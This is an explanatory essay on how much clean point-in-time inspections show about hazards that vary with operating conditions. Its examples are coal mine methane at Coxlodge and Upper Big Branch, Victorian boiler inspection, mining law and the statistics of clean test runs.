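# Point-in-Time Inspection and Continuous Monitoring for Hazards That Depend on Operating Conditions

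## Can a clean inspection show that a hazard is absent?

To find out whether a machine, building or workplace is safe, a competent person usually inspects it on a particular day, and if they find nothing wrong, work continues until the next inspection. This works well enough for faults that persist, but some hazards come and go with operating conditions. Coal gives off methane, for instance, and more of it enters a mine's workings when the outside air pressure falls, so a mine can be safe on Monday and explosive by Friday. For such hazards, it is much less clear what a clean inspection shows, or how far continuous monitoring can make up for its limits.

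In *Scenes and Incidents from the Life of a Practical Miner* (1872), Robert Scott reviewed the inquest evidence on an explosion at Coxlodge Colliery, near Newcastle upon Tyne, where he had once run the ventilation. Four days before the explosion, one witness had walked through the relevant part of the pit and, as Scott retells it, found it "as clear of gas as Newcastle Town Moor", a large open common.

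Other records fit this account. The Northern Mine Research Society's *Coxlodge Colliery Explosion* dates the disaster to 6 March 1863 and lists twenty dead, the youngest aged twelve. Newcastle's heritage record, Sitelines' *Coxlodge Colliery, Regent Pit*, adds six who died later of burns and gas poisoning. The first witness at the inquest was the head viewer (the pit's chief manager), a Mr Maddison, who said he had examined all the workings on the Monday before and found them safe. He is presumably Scott's unnamed witness. A deputy, George Turnbull, had inspected the working places on the day of the explosion. The jury cleared all the officials of blame and recommended an end to naked lights.

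There are two accounts of where the gas had been. An expert whom the owners brought in afterwards concluded that a miner named Bell had broken through into an old tunnel where gas had lodged, and that his candle lit it. Scott thought that gas had been collecting for months, outside the air current, along the north side of a goaf, the cavity left after miners take out the coal. He thought it moved towards the men's candles when somebody opened a door or the ventilation dropped. His chemistry is dated (he takes firedamp, the miners' name for the mostly methane gas that coal releases, to be hydrogen), and he admits that he made no inquiries of his own. But on either account, Maddison may well have told the truth about what he saw.

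Scott also mentions that another witness examined the site two days after the explosion and found the air "sweet", with no gas at all. By then, Scott explains, the officials had put up doors and barriers to force air into that corner of the pit.

### Hazards, conditions and two ways of missing something

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from the harm it can cause. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 manual by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas for a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A chemical plant that leaks poison into an empty valley while the wind blows away from the town is hazardous even if nobody is hurt. So a long record without accidents is weak evidence that nobody was ever in danger. At Coxlodge, gas could have drifted through a tunnel many times without igniting because no candle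 was near.

Operating conditions are the load, inputs, environment and use under which a system runs at a given time. In a mine, they include which doors are open, how much air is moving, whether miners are removing coal pillars, and the weather above ground. A condition-dependent hazard appears only under some operating conditions.

Maddison's Monday walk was a point-in-time inspection, meaning that it observed the system on one occasion. The annual MOT test of British cars is another. *The MOT certificate*, a page on the Northern Ireland government's website nidirect, warns drivers that the certificate covers the car's condition at the time of the test and does not mean that the car will stay roadworthy until the certificate expires. Continuous monitoring is observation that runs whenever the system runs, with an alarm or a response attached. Scott describes a crude Victorian attempt at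 it. The air coming back from one district of his colliery was so foul that the master set three experienced men to watch it night and day, eight hours each. The watch was continuous, but whether it was monitoring in the full sense depends on what the man on duty could do when the air got worse.

An inspector can miss a hazard in two different ways, and much of the confusion about clean results (inspections or tests that found no sign of the hazard) comes from failing to distinguish them.

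One way to miss a hazard is to look straight at it and fail to see it. Detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds the hazard when it is present at that moment. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) defines the chance of detecting a species in the same way, and points out that failing to detect the species does not imply absence unless that chance is 1. The data came from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads for three minutes after sundown at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites. After allowing for toads that were present but silent, the researchers estimated that about 49% of the sites were occupied. For a second species, the spring peeper, the chance of detection varied with air temperature, and statistical models that left temperature out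 fitted so badly that they got practically no weight. The researchers suspected that part of this effect came from the calling season tailing off towards summer.

An inspection can also miss a hazard because it happens at the wrong time. Coverage is the extent to which the conditions during inspection include those in which the hazard appears. A more patient listener might detect a toad that is in the pond but silent. But if the toad visits only after heavy rain and every listener comes in dry weather, better hearing will not help, because the toad is not there.

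### What sets a condition-dependent hazard apart

A permanent defect, such as a staircase built without a handrail, does not raise the problem of coverage. It is present no matter who inspects or when, so one competent inspection is enough to determine whether it exists.

Tyre tread wears away slowly, so an inspector who checks it often enough for the rate of wear will find the tyre thin before it is dangerous, and can roughly estimate from the tread depth how long it has left. The failure of a headlamp bulb is closer to random and comes without warning, so a test can at most show that the bulb has already failed. *Driving for Work*, by Driving for Better Business, gives worn tyres and failed lights as reasons why an MOT pass does not show that a vehicle is safe today. It adds that huge numbers of vehicles fail the test, and that those vehicles must have been on the road in an unsafe state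 for days, weeks or months beforehand.

Some roofs leak only when the wind drives rain from the west. A surveyor could visit such a roof on ten dry days and find no leak each time. The leak depends on the weather, not on wear or chance failure between visits, so another inspection on a dry day would add little. Repeated inspections are much more useful for a tyre than for this roof, unless the visits to the roof happen to fall in different weather.

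The gap in the slates is a permanent defect, and a surveyor who climbs onto the roof can see it in any weather. It is often best to look for a lasting cause like this instead of the passing hazard. At the Coxlodge inquest, the mines inspector, Matthias Dunn, pressed Maddison on such a cause when he said that places among the remaining pillars had no ventilation, which was as true on the quiet Monday as on the Friday. But this method works only if somebody knows what the cause looks like. The *STPA Handbook* keeps hazards and their causes strictly apart for a related reason, because an analyst who starts from a list of component failures can easily overlook causes that nobody thought to list. People who do not understand how a hazard arises can only look for the hazard itself, and whether they find it depends on the conditions during the visit.

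### The argument and its four premises

An inspection that finds nothing shows that a hazard is absent only if four further things are true. Some people draw that conclusion from the inspection alone. The motoring organisation RAC reported in *MOT fail drivers wrongly believe test pass guarantees safety* that 38% of motorists thought their brakes were fine because the car had passed its MOT.

1. **There were enough looks, with a good enough instrument.** If not, the hazard may have been present and the inspector simply missed it, as an MOT tester must miss a fault inside a part that the rules do not let him dismantle, a limit that the trade guide *What the MOT does and doesn't do* points out.
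2. **The looks met the conditions in which the hazard appears.** If not, a perfect instrument in expert hands will still give a clean result, because there is nothing yet to find.
3. **The inspection did not change those conditions.** If it did, the inspector has seen how the system is during inspections, as when a pit manager who expects a visit on Tuesday sends extra air round the workings on Monday night.
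4. **Nothing relevant has changed since.** If something has, a finding that was true on the day no longer describes the system; Matters of Testing, the British government's blog for MOT testers, gives the case of a car with a valid MOT and a defect that came about after it.

Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. A mine owner who buys a better gas detector strengthens the first premise but not the second. Repeating the inspection does not always help either. Scott recalled going "many a time" with his lamp to the end of an old tunnel at Coxlodge, probably the one in the inquest evidence, and never finding gas there, though there was plenty to the south and west. At that time the tunnel connected only with the passage that led to it. His clean results may have been good evidence about the tunnel while it had one entrance, but they were very weak evidence about its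 condition after a miner had knocked a hole in it.

The first premise is the easiest to quantify and gets most of the attention. In their simulations, MacKenzie and colleagues found that estimates became unreliable when the chance of detection on each visit was low, and they advise particular caution when it is below about 0.15 and there have been fewer than seven visits. With so little information, it is difficult to distinguish a site without the species from one where it has not yet been detected. But their method also assumes something like the fourth premise, that no site gains or loses the species during the survey. To make that assumption reasonable, the researchers discarded all records from before the first detection of each species and after the last. They could do this because the detections showed roughly when the animals were present, but an inspector whose visits have all been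 clean has no such dates.

The second premise is therefore hard to establish for condition-dependent hazards. To know that the inspections took place under the right conditions, someone must already know which conditions bring out the hazard, and they cannot learn that from a series of clean results.

Which premise failed at Coxlodge is uncertain. If the owners' expert was right, the gas may already have been in the old tunnel on Monday, hidden behind coal, and Maddison's inspection was not good enough to find it. Bell then changed the pit by breaking through. If Scott was right, the doors were shut and the air was flowing during Maddison's inspection, so he never met the conditions that brought the gas out. The examination two days after the explosion is easier to explain. The officials had changed the ventilation before the witness looked, so his report was correct but described a mine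 ventilated differently than at the time of the explosion.

### Absent, rare, or caught in time

Few inspectors, if pressed, would insist that a clean result proves a hazard is absent. They would say that the hazard is unlikely, or that somebody would notice it before anyone was harmed. Both are sensible, but they are different claims rather than milder versions of "absent", and they need different evidence.

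A hazard is absent only if none of the conditions the system will meet can produce it. Inspection alone seldom establishes this, but an explanation of how the hazard arises might. Scott offers one. He tells the Coxlodge officials to build an arch that carries air over the main roadway and into the passages on the north side, where the gas naturally collects, and promises that they will "never more see one particle" of it. He bases this promise on his theory of how gas moves underground, not on a count of clean visits. Scott was confident in the theory and it was partly wrong, which weakens his promise, but reasoning from the mechanism is the right kind of argument for the absence of a hazard.

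A rare hazard occasionally appears under the conditions of real use. After a gas explosion at Coxlodge, George Short told the inquest that he had worked there for fifteen years and had not seen gas in the mine, according to the Northern Mine Research Society. His testimony is some evidence that gas was rare, at least where he worked and given how the owners ran the pit in those years, but it is poor evidence that there was none. How often a hazard appears also depends on how the system is used, so the old frequency may no longer apply if the owners start taking out pillars in a new district.

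The third claim is that the hazard may appear, perhaps often, but somebody or something will detect it and act before it does harm. The *STPA Handbook* states this kind of requirement separately from the requirement to prevent the hazard. Aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another, and if they fail to, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Showing that the second requirement is met requires knowing how fast the hazard develops, how quickly the alarm comes, and what people do when they hear it. Daily inspection can fall well short of meeting this requirement. Turnbull had inspected Bell's working place on the day of the explosion and was blasting coal in the pit about ten minutes before the gas exploded.

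Finding a hazard does no good if nobody acts on it. Burradon, a colliery under the same owner, exploded in 1860, killing seventy-six people according to Sitelines. Scott says that a lamp had filled with burning gas during a visit by two officials some weeks earlier, and that nobody removed the danger. The inspection had found the hazard, so better instruments or more frequent visits would not have fixed the failure to act.

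A mine that gives off gas every day, with working detectors and men who leave when the alarm sounds, may therefore be safer than one where gas appears once in ten years and nobody is watching. Clean results can give some evidence that a hazard is rare and, under the four premises, that it is absent. They give almost no evidence that a hazard will be caught in time, because an inspector who finds no gas has not seen how the detectors and the men respond to it.

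## Periodic inspection of boilers and coal mines

Victorian engineers relied on periodic inspection to prevent boiler explosions and gas explosions in coal mines. It suited boilers much better, because a corroded plate stays corroded until someone finds it, whereas gas can enter a mine after the inspector has left.

### Steam boilers

A steam boiler is a closed vessel that holds water and steam under pressure. Water corrodes the plates from the inside, and damp brickwork can corrode them from the outside, until the thinnest part gives way. This usually takes years. If a plate starts out ten millimetres thick and loses half a millimetre a year, it takes eight years to reach an unsafe thickness of six millimetres. An inspector who comes once a year has seven chances to notice the thinning before then.

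The inspector can also do the job while the boiler is cold, as it must be for him to climb inside. The owner puts out the fire and drains the water, and the inspector goes in with a lamp and a hammer, looking for pits and grooves and tapping the plates to hear where they are thin. A boiler bursts only under pressure, but a corroded plate is just as thin without it, so the inspector can find the weakness without seeing the boiler in operation.

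In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of mill owners set up the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which organised this kind of inspection for its members. Members paid a subscription, and the association's engineers examined their boilers and told them what to repair. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined inspection with insurance. If one of its inspectors passed a boiler that then burst, the company had to pay, so it had a strong reason to inspect carefully. It could also learn from each claim what its inspectors had missed.

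Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions, and the Board of Trade could then inquire into the cause. The Act did not require boilers to be inspected beforehand. Inspection became compulsory in factories in 1901, at intervals of no more than fourteen months. The inquiries also helped inspectors by showing them where to look for defects, such as behind damp brickwork, where a boiler plate could waste away.

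Periodic inspection dealt with slow hazards in boilers, but some failures developed quickly. If the water level drops below the top of the furnace, the exposed metal overheats and can fail within minutes. An inspector examining a cold, empty boiler learns almost nothing about this danger, because it depends on how the attendant runs the boiler from hour to hour. Engineers therefore fitted devices that worked whenever the boiler was running, such as a glass gauge that showed the water level and a soft metal plug that melted when the water no longer covered it, releasing steam as a warning.

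### How a falling barometer draws gas into a mine

Firedamp is more like low water in a boiler than like corrosion. As miners remove the coal, the roof usually collapses behind them and fills the mined-out area, called the goaf (gob in the US), with broken rock. Methane keeps seeping into the gaps from leftover coal and nearby seams. Deep inside the goaf, there may be too much methane and too little oxygen for anything to burn. Around the edges, where the methane meets fresh air, the gas is often in the explosive range of roughly 5% to 15% methane.

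Lolon and Brune (2018), in *Barometric-Induced Gob Breathing*, explain what happens to this gas when the weather changes:

1. The air pressure at the surface falls, and the pressure in the mine's open roadways falls with it almost immediately.
2. The pressure inside the goaf falls more slowly, because gas has to find its way out through the broken rock.
3. While the goaf lags behind, its pressure is higher than usual compared with the roadways, and this pushes gas out.
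4. The gas in the goaf also expands as its pressure drops, which carries the explosive fringe outwards into passages where there may be people and machinery.
5. Once the pressure outside stops falling, the goaf catches up and the extra flow stops. If the pressure rises, fresh air pushes back into the goaf.

In their computer simulations, pressure in the goaf took between 1.2 and 2.8 minutes to adjust to falls in atmospheric pressure of 100 to 2,000 pascals (normal atmospheric pressure is about 101,000). In a storm, though, atmospheric pressure keeps falling for hours, and the goaf releases gas the whole time.

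In their model, the amount of gas released depends on the size of the pressure fall, not its speed. Speed matters because the ventilation has to dilute the gas as it arrives. An earlier paper, *CFD Studies on the Phenomenon of Gob Breathing Induced by Barometric Pressure* (Lolon, Brune and colleagues, 2016), gives enough detail for a rough calculation. The rubble in its simulated goaf is about 3,100 metres long, 380 metres wide and 13 metres high. If gaps make up a tenth of the rubble, the low end of the paper's range, it holds around 1.5 million cubic metres of gas. A fall of 5,000 pascals is about 5% of atmospheric pressure, so the gas expands by about 5% and pushes out about 75,000 cubic metres.

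If that fall in pressure takes four days, the goaf releases about 0.2 cubic metres of gas a second into an air current of about 50 cubic metres a second. Even if the gas is pure methane, it makes up less than 0.5% of the mixture. If the fall takes five hours, the goaf releases over 4 cubic metres a second, and methane could reach 8% of the mixture, well inside the explosive range. Pressure does fall that fast in severe storms. The researchers cite changes of 3,400 to 6,800 pascals within two to ten hours, compared with an ordinary daily swing of 300 to 400.

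Real goaf gas is not pure methane and does not mix evenly with the air, so this calculation shows only why the speed of a pressure drop matters. A slow drop can still be dangerous in particular places. When Lolon and colleagues simulated a drop of nearly 2,000 pascals over four days, explosive gas filled the bleeder entries, the airways that carry gas away from the goaf, within the first day. Nobody can enter a goaf to check the model, which is the main weakness of this evidence, and the researchers concede that the atmosphere inside is largely unknown. But several field studies they cite measured more methane in the neighbouring airways when barometric pressure fell.

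An examiner who tests the edge of a goaf (a mined-out area) while barometric pressure is rising will probably find fresh air flowing into it, though the air at the same spot may be explosive that night.

### Did the weather cause the explosions?

Robert H. Scott, director of the Meteorological Office, and William Galloway tried to find out how many explosions were caused by falling air pressure, which draws out methane. In *Colliery Explosions and Weather* (1872), they compared the Stonyhurst observatory's continuous records of pressure and temperature for 1868 to 1870 with the dates of explosions, including non-fatal ones, which they collected from the mine inspectors. Of 550 explosions, they thought that 266 (48%) might be due to air pressure and 123 (22%) to temperature. They could not explain the other 161 by the weather.

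Temperature mattered because many pits relied on natural ventilation. Air underground was usually warmer than air outside, so it rose up one shaft and drew fresh air down another. At 50 fathoms (about 90 metres), a mine stayed at around 55°F (13°C). When the outside air was that warm, the draught stopped and gas could build up. Scott and Galloway found that the first hot days of spring brought explosions.

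One of their cases resembles the later examination at Coxlodge, where the ventilation had changed by the time the witness saw the mine. After a fatal explosion, an inspector declared the cause inexplicable because the pit had such strong natural ventilation. But the explosion had happened on a warm day, and both of his visits afterwards were on colder days.

The figure of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same weather passed without an explosion. Scott and Galloway did not require an explosion to coincide with the lowest pressure, because foul air might take days to clear from the workings. They pointed out that some explosions came two or three days later. But a window that wide includes many explosions by chance. If an area of low pressure passed over once a week and any explosion in the next three days counted, three days in every seven would qualify, and about 43%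 of explosions would seem linked to the barometer even if the weather had no effect.

Scott and Galloway also noticed a bias in the other direction. When a pit was so full of gas that the men stayed out, nobody was there to set off an explosion, and the records did not include that day. Counting explosions therefore underestimates how often bad weather made mines dangerous. Scott and Galloway also rejected an earlier writer's claim that explosions followed a regular yearly cycle. They tested the claim, made by Dobson, by plotting fatal accidents for two separate decades, and found that the curves hardly resembled each other.

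American researchers later came to conflicting conclusions. According to TIME's *Explosion Weather*, the meteorologist Charles Hosler looked at 41 major explosions in American coal mines since 1936 and found a sharp drop in atmospheric pressure in all but one. About two-thirds of the explosions happened a day or so after the pressure reached its lowest point. The pattern is striking, but it also needs to be compared with ordinary days, because sharp drops are common in an American winter.

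An early study by F. Able denied a connection between barometric pressure and mine explosions. McIntosh (1957) recounts in *Danger Period In Coal Mines Following A Low Pressure Passage* that Able found half of the explosions took place while the barometer was rising, when the methane in a ventilated mine should be decreasing. This would be expected if pressure had no effect, but it might also happen if the danger outlasted the fall in pressure. Hosler found that explosions in anthracite (hard coal) mines were closely associated with low pressure, while those in bituminous (softer coal) mines tended to come as the pressure rose again after a low. McIntosh notes that in bituminous mines the coal dust can explode as well as the methane. One possible explanation for the delay is that the cold air that often follows a storm dries out the dust and increases this danger.

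The seasonal evidence has the same complication. Lolon and colleagues report that ten of the twelve major American explosions after 1970 happened between November and April. If explosions were equally likely in both halves of the year, ten or more out of twelve would fall in that half only about 2% of the time. The winter effect is therefore probably real, but winter brings both sharp pressure changes and dry air, and a count by month cannot separate their effects. It is fairly safe to say that falling pressure makes a gassy mine more dangerous, but much less certain what proportion of disasters it explains.

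### Explosions where nobody had found gas

Coal dust caused another problem for inspectors, because for a long time they looked for firedamp instead. In March 1890 The Colliery Engineer, an American mining journal, printed a report by the Pennsylvania mine inspector Roger Hampson that mentions explosions at two French collieries. One, which the report calls Berandine, exploded in 1877, though nobody had detected firedamp there for twenty-two years. The other, Campagnac, exploded in 1875, though nobody had ever detected firedamp there.

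Berandine may have been free of gas, as twenty-two years of clean results suggested, but coal dust could still explode there. Fine dust lying on the floor does not burn easily, but a gunpowder blast can throw it into the air and light it in the same instant. The flame then raises and burns more dust as it travels. A small gas explosion can start the same process.

Hampson tried to explain the deaths of seventeen people at the Kettle Creek company's No. 2 mine in Pennsylvania in November 1888. The explosion began where four men were using dynamite to blast a drainage ditch, but twelve of the dead were in other tunnels, trying to escape. A few minutes after the explosion, a foreman went in with naked lights and ignited nothing. Hampson and several others then searched every working place with safety lamps, repeated the search the next day, and found no gas either time. Another party found none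 later that week. Hampson concluded that coal dust had burned along the tunnels and suffocated the men, and wrote that he expected ridicule for saying so.

His searches are weaker evidence than he supposed, because an explosion can burn up the gas that caused it. The burnt dust he traced from room to room is better evidence, since it marks where the flame had been. Others already took dust seriously as a cause. In Britain, Robert L. Galloway, in *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (1882), wrote that dust might account for explosions too violent for the amount of gas that could have been present, and proposed watering the roads to keep the dust down. American mine owners took longer to persuade. Harris, Man and Harteis, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), date the change to the disasters of 1907 and the experiments of Taffanel in France and Rice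 in the United States.

Inspection had failed to control the hazard of coal dust for decades, but once people understood the mechanism, dust was much easier to inspect for than gas. The amount of dust does not change with barometric pressure, as the amount of gas does. An inspector can see dust on the floor, take a sample and have a laboratory measure how much of it will burn. The standard remedy is to spread crushed limestone or similar "rock dust" over the coal dust until the mixture cannot carry a flame, and the inspector can sample that mixture too.

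### Inspection by law

Miners were checking for gas long before any law required it. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) quotes a description from 1677 of a colliery at Mostyn in north Wales. After some small explosions, the owners appointed an especially resolute man to go down first each morning. He wore wet rags, crawled on his belly and held out a long pole with lighted candles on the end to burn off the gas before the others arrived. Boyd regards him as the forerunner of the colliery fireman, who made a similar round with a safety lamp.

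The fireman's round became a legal duty in stages. The Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850 gave government inspectors the right to go underground, but at first there were only four for the whole country. One was Matthias Dunn, who later questioned the head viewer at the Coxlodge inquest. Four men could not check the air in every pit every day, but they could examine how a mine was laid out and managed, and investigate after an accident. Boyd's history records repeated petitions from miners for more inspection, and Parliament passed further Acts in 1855, 1860, 1862 and 1872.

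The Act of 1872 made the mine's own staff responsible for day-to-day inspection. If anyone had found inflammable gas in the previous twelve months, a competent person had to inspect the workings with a safety lamp before each shift began. Otherwise, one inspection every twenty-four hours was enough. The rule reasonably directed effort towards gassy mines, but it treated a year of clean results as grounds for looking less often. Under such a rule, Campagnac would have needed only one inspection every twenty-four hours.

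The Act also required a barometer and a thermometer near the entrance to any mine where dangerous gas had been found. They warned the manager earlier than a lamp could, because the pressure starts to fall before the gas has filled the roadways. But the rule did not require any particular action when the reading was low, such as increasing the ventilation or keeping the men out.

Robert Galloway criticized mines that kept careful weather records but went on blasting with gunpowder among the gas. He called this "straining at a gnat and swallowing a camel". His argument is good because removing the flame protects miners from gas that no inspector has found. He also described how large volumes of gas sometimes burst suddenly from the coal or the floor, which a barometer could not predict and many well-informed people had long refused to believe. At Jarrow Colliery in 1834, a sudden discharge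 reached the miners' naked lights and exploded. By the 1880s, some collieries drilled ahead of the workings, or down into the floor, to release such gas in a controlled way.

In the United States, individual states set up mining bureaus first, and the federal Bureau of Mines gained powers gradually, as the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* (1942) relates. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required at least four inspections of every underground coal mine each year, with extra spot inspections for especially gassy mines. The Mine Act of 1977 kept the four full inspections and tied the number of spot inspections more closely to the amount of gas. The schedule depends on how much methane the mine gives off in twenty-four hours:

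| Methane released in 24 hours | Minimum frequency of spot inspections |
|---|---|
| More than 200,000 cubic feet | One every 15 working days |
| More than 500,000 cubic feet | One every 10 working days |
| More than 1,000,000 cubic feet | One every 5 working days |

The spot inspections must come at irregular intervals so that the operator cannot prepare for them. Their schedule is based on the mine's total methane output, which is sensible because more can go wrong in a mine that releases more gas. But the schedule does not account for the weather or the work in progress. A storm can take full effect in an afternoon, and even the shortest interval between inspections is long by comparison.

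### Methane monitors

American mines therefore do not rely on government inspectors alone. The operator's examiners check the workings before and during each shift, and the law requires methane monitors on the machines that cut coal. A monitor must warn when methane reaches 1% and cut off the machine's power at 2%, well below the roughly 5% at which methane becomes explosive. The cut-off matters as much as the sensor because it removes a source of sparks without waiting for anyone to decide.

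Monitoring is less complete away from the machines. Lolon and Brune say that most longwall mines have to check their bleeder systems only once a week, using a handheld detector. Gas can come out of a goaf within minutes, so a weekly check can miss it, and the examiner has to enter an area that may be explosive. They recommend sensors that continuously send gas and pressure readings to the surface. Some mines instead draw air through long tubes to an analyser. This avoids putting electrical equipment underground, but the air takes time to reach the analyser, and the system may miss a brief release.

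A machine-mounted monitor measures only the air at its sensor, and it works only if the mine's operators leave it connected. Both limits are relevant to the Upper Big Branch case.

### The Upper Big Branch explosion

Upper Big Branch was a large coal mine at Montcoal, West Virginia, run by Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. An explosion there on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners and seriously injured two. It was the deadliest American coal mining disaster in nearly forty years. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration later published a long internal review of its conduct at the mine (MSHA, 2012).

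The explosion began on a longwall, a long face of coal cut by a machine called a shearer that travels along it. According to the agency's accident investigators, methane had collected at the tailgate, the end of the face where the used air leaves. The shearer, which had worn cutting bits and was missing some of its water sprays, ignited the gas while cutting there. The flame reached a larger pocket of methane and set off a small explosion. This raised coal dust, which carried the explosion through the whole northern part of the mine.

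In 2004, methane poured into a longwall section through cracks in the floor, and MSHA's technical specialists traced the cracks to a particular geological zone. They described several ways to reduce the danger from future inflows, but the mine's ventilation plan never included any of them. The two officials who knew about the inflows moved to other jobs. Their successors were unaware of the inflows, and the technical reports were not in the files they used to review ventilation plans. When the company submitted a new plan in 2009, nobody raised what the agency had learned about the conditions under which gas entered the mine.

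Inspectors visited often enough to know that the mine was badly run. In the eighteen months before the explosion, they carried out six regular inspections and 46 spot inspections for methane, roughly one spot inspection every twelve days. They cited 684 violations, and MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. In the 2009 financial year, the mine received more of one serious class of citations and orders than any other mine in the country. Even so, the inspectors missed some of the problems that mattered most on 5 April.

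Part of the reason was that inspectors did not examine the whole mine, although the law requires them to. The internal review found that they left out some areas during each of the six regular inspections, and the explosion passed through areas they had missed in the last one they completed. On the day of the explosion, an inspector was in the southern part of the mine, about four miles from where the blast started, and left before it happened.

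MSHA staff also logged only 2,682 hours at the mine during those eighteen months. That would cover about a fifth of the period if no two inspectors were ever there at the same time, and each inspector could be in only one part of a mine that extended for miles. The company did not restart longwall mining until September 2009, so for almost a year of the eighteen months, inspectors were sampling the air in a mine where the longwall, and the collapsing goaf behind it, did not yet exist in its later form. Clean readings from that period were weak evidence of gas conditions at the tailgate in April 2010.

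But inspectors also missed hazards that were present during their visits, and these failures did not depend on the time of day or the weather. From December 2009 the approved plan required extra roof supports along the tailgate. Inspectors went through that passage four times without citing the company for leaving them out. They also did not recognise the build-up of coal dust in the tailgate entries. In several newly mined areas they took no dust samples, because they were following an out-of-date procedure. In older areas MSHA instructed them to judge the rock dust by eye, although studies had shown that this was unreliable.

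The internal review also describes how the company hid problems from inspectors. It warned foremen of inspections so that they could correct violations before an inspector got underground, recorded hazards in internal production reports instead of the official examination books, and intimidated miners who might have reported problems. It also failed to report injuries. After MSHA corrected the figures, the mine's rate of injuries that caused miners to miss work was 89% higher for 2008 and 76% higher for 2009 than the company had reported. Even so, the official examination books contained hundreds of entries from the last four months showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, and the inspectors made little use of them.

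The monitors at Upper Big Branch could be tampered with, so the presence of one did not prove that it would stop a machine. In 2012 a superintendent at the mine pleaded guilty to conspiring against federal inspectors. He had given warning of inspections and, in February 2010, had ordered someone to rewire the methane monitor on a mining machine so that the machine could keep cutting coal. That machine was not the longwall shearer, so the rewiring does not explain the explosion two months later.

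MSHA's internal review listed many failures by the agency but found no evidence that they had caused the explosion, for which it held the company responsible. A panel of four experts, appointed by the director of NIOSH at the Secretary of Labor's request, accepted this but thought the review had left out the more useful question of whether better enforcement would have prevented the disaster. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) divides the explosion into three events and considers each separately.

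Inspectors could not have prevented the first event, the ignition at the shearer, on any given shift. The panel thought they could probably have prevented the second, the build-up of methane. If they had enforced the roof-support rule, the roof fall that reduced airflow near the tailgate would have been unlikely, and the air would have carried the gas away. For the third event, the panel concluded that proper action over the coal dust in the preceding months would have resulted in either the dust being made harmless or the mine not operating. Overall, it judged that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and "possibly could have prevented" it.

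The argument about methane is less secure than the one about dust. It assumes that the supports would have held, that the airflow would have continued, and that the gas arrived slowly enough for that airflow to cope. Massey blamed a sudden, massive inflow of natural gas, which better ventilation might not have diluted in time, although MSHA's investigators did not accept this account. The argument about dust does not depend on who was right about the gas. Coal dust had been lying in the mine for a long time, and a phone call warning that an inspector was on his way would not have given foremen time to treat all of it. The Independent Assessment Panel similarly says that the company could not have hidden either the dust or the missing supports. Without enough dust to burn, an explosion at the longwall might still have killed men there, but it would probably not have spread through the northern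 half of the mine.

MSHA afterwards tightened the rule on dust, and since June 2011 a permanent regulation has required at least 80% of the dust throughout an underground coal mine to be incombustible. An inspector can check this on any day, and the rock dust works whether or not anybody has detected gas.

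## How much a run of clean results can show

Firedamp comes and goes, so one clean gas reading is weak evidence of safety, and the natural remedy is to test many times. How much a run of clean results shows depends on the number of tests and how the testers chose them.

In the most favourable case, tests are sampled at random from real operating conditions, so each condition comes up about as often in testing as in real use. Engineers call the frequency of each condition in real use the operational profile. An examiner could come close to this case by visiting a mine at randomly chosen hours throughout the year, as could an engineer by running a flight computer on data from randomly chosen stretches of real flights. Tests that never include the hazard's conditions are a separate problem.

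### The rule of three

Suppose a hazard appears on a fraction p of occasions, and the test always finds it when it is there. One test then comes back clean with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all n of them come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the value of p at which a completely clean run would be surprising, with only a 5% chance:

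(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. After n clean results, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on how often the hazard appears is about 1%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. If the hazard appeared on 1% of occasions, all 300 tests would miss it about 4.9% of the time. At a rate of 2%, they would all miss it about 0.2% of the time. But if the hazard appeared on one occasion in a thousand, all 300 tests would be clean about 74% of the time. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the bound after 300 tests rises to about 1.5%.

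*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule, as regulators require, when a side effect has not turned up in their trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the bound is one patient in 500. The rule also works for subgroups, but n then counts only the people in the subgroup. If 60 of the patients were over eighty, the bound for that age group is one in 20.

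The bound for a given operating condition depends on the number of tests made under that condition. If an examiner makes 300 clean visits to a mine in a year but only ten fall during a sharp drop in air pressure, the 95% upper bound on the chance that gas is present during such a drop is about 26%. The 3/n approximation gives 30%, which is a little too high because there are so few tests. An instrument that detects gas only half the time it is present needs about twice as many clean results to support the same bound.

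The calculation above gives the probability of a clean run at an assumed rate. To work back from a clean run to the chance that a given rate is the true one, we also need to know how plausible that rate was before the tests. The result therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, though even specialists put it this way. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), for example, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement.

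### What a clean result does to the odds

According to Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hazard after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a clean result, this ratio is the chance of a clean result if the hazard exists, divided by the chance of one if it does not.

Suppose a hazard either appears on 1% of occasions or never appears. Each clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which hardly changes the odds. But the ratios multiply, so 300 clean tests have a combined ratio of about 0.049, which cuts the odds by a factor of about twenty. Someone who initially gave the hazard a 50% chance of existing would now give it just under 5%. Someone who was 90% sure of it, perhaps because a similar mine had exploded, would still give it a 31% chance.

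If the hazard appears on only one occasion in 10,000, the ratio for all 300 tests is 0.97, and a person who began 50% sure that the hazard exists ends 49% sure. If the hazard could never have appeared during the tests, the ratio is 1 and the results should not change anyone's estimate.

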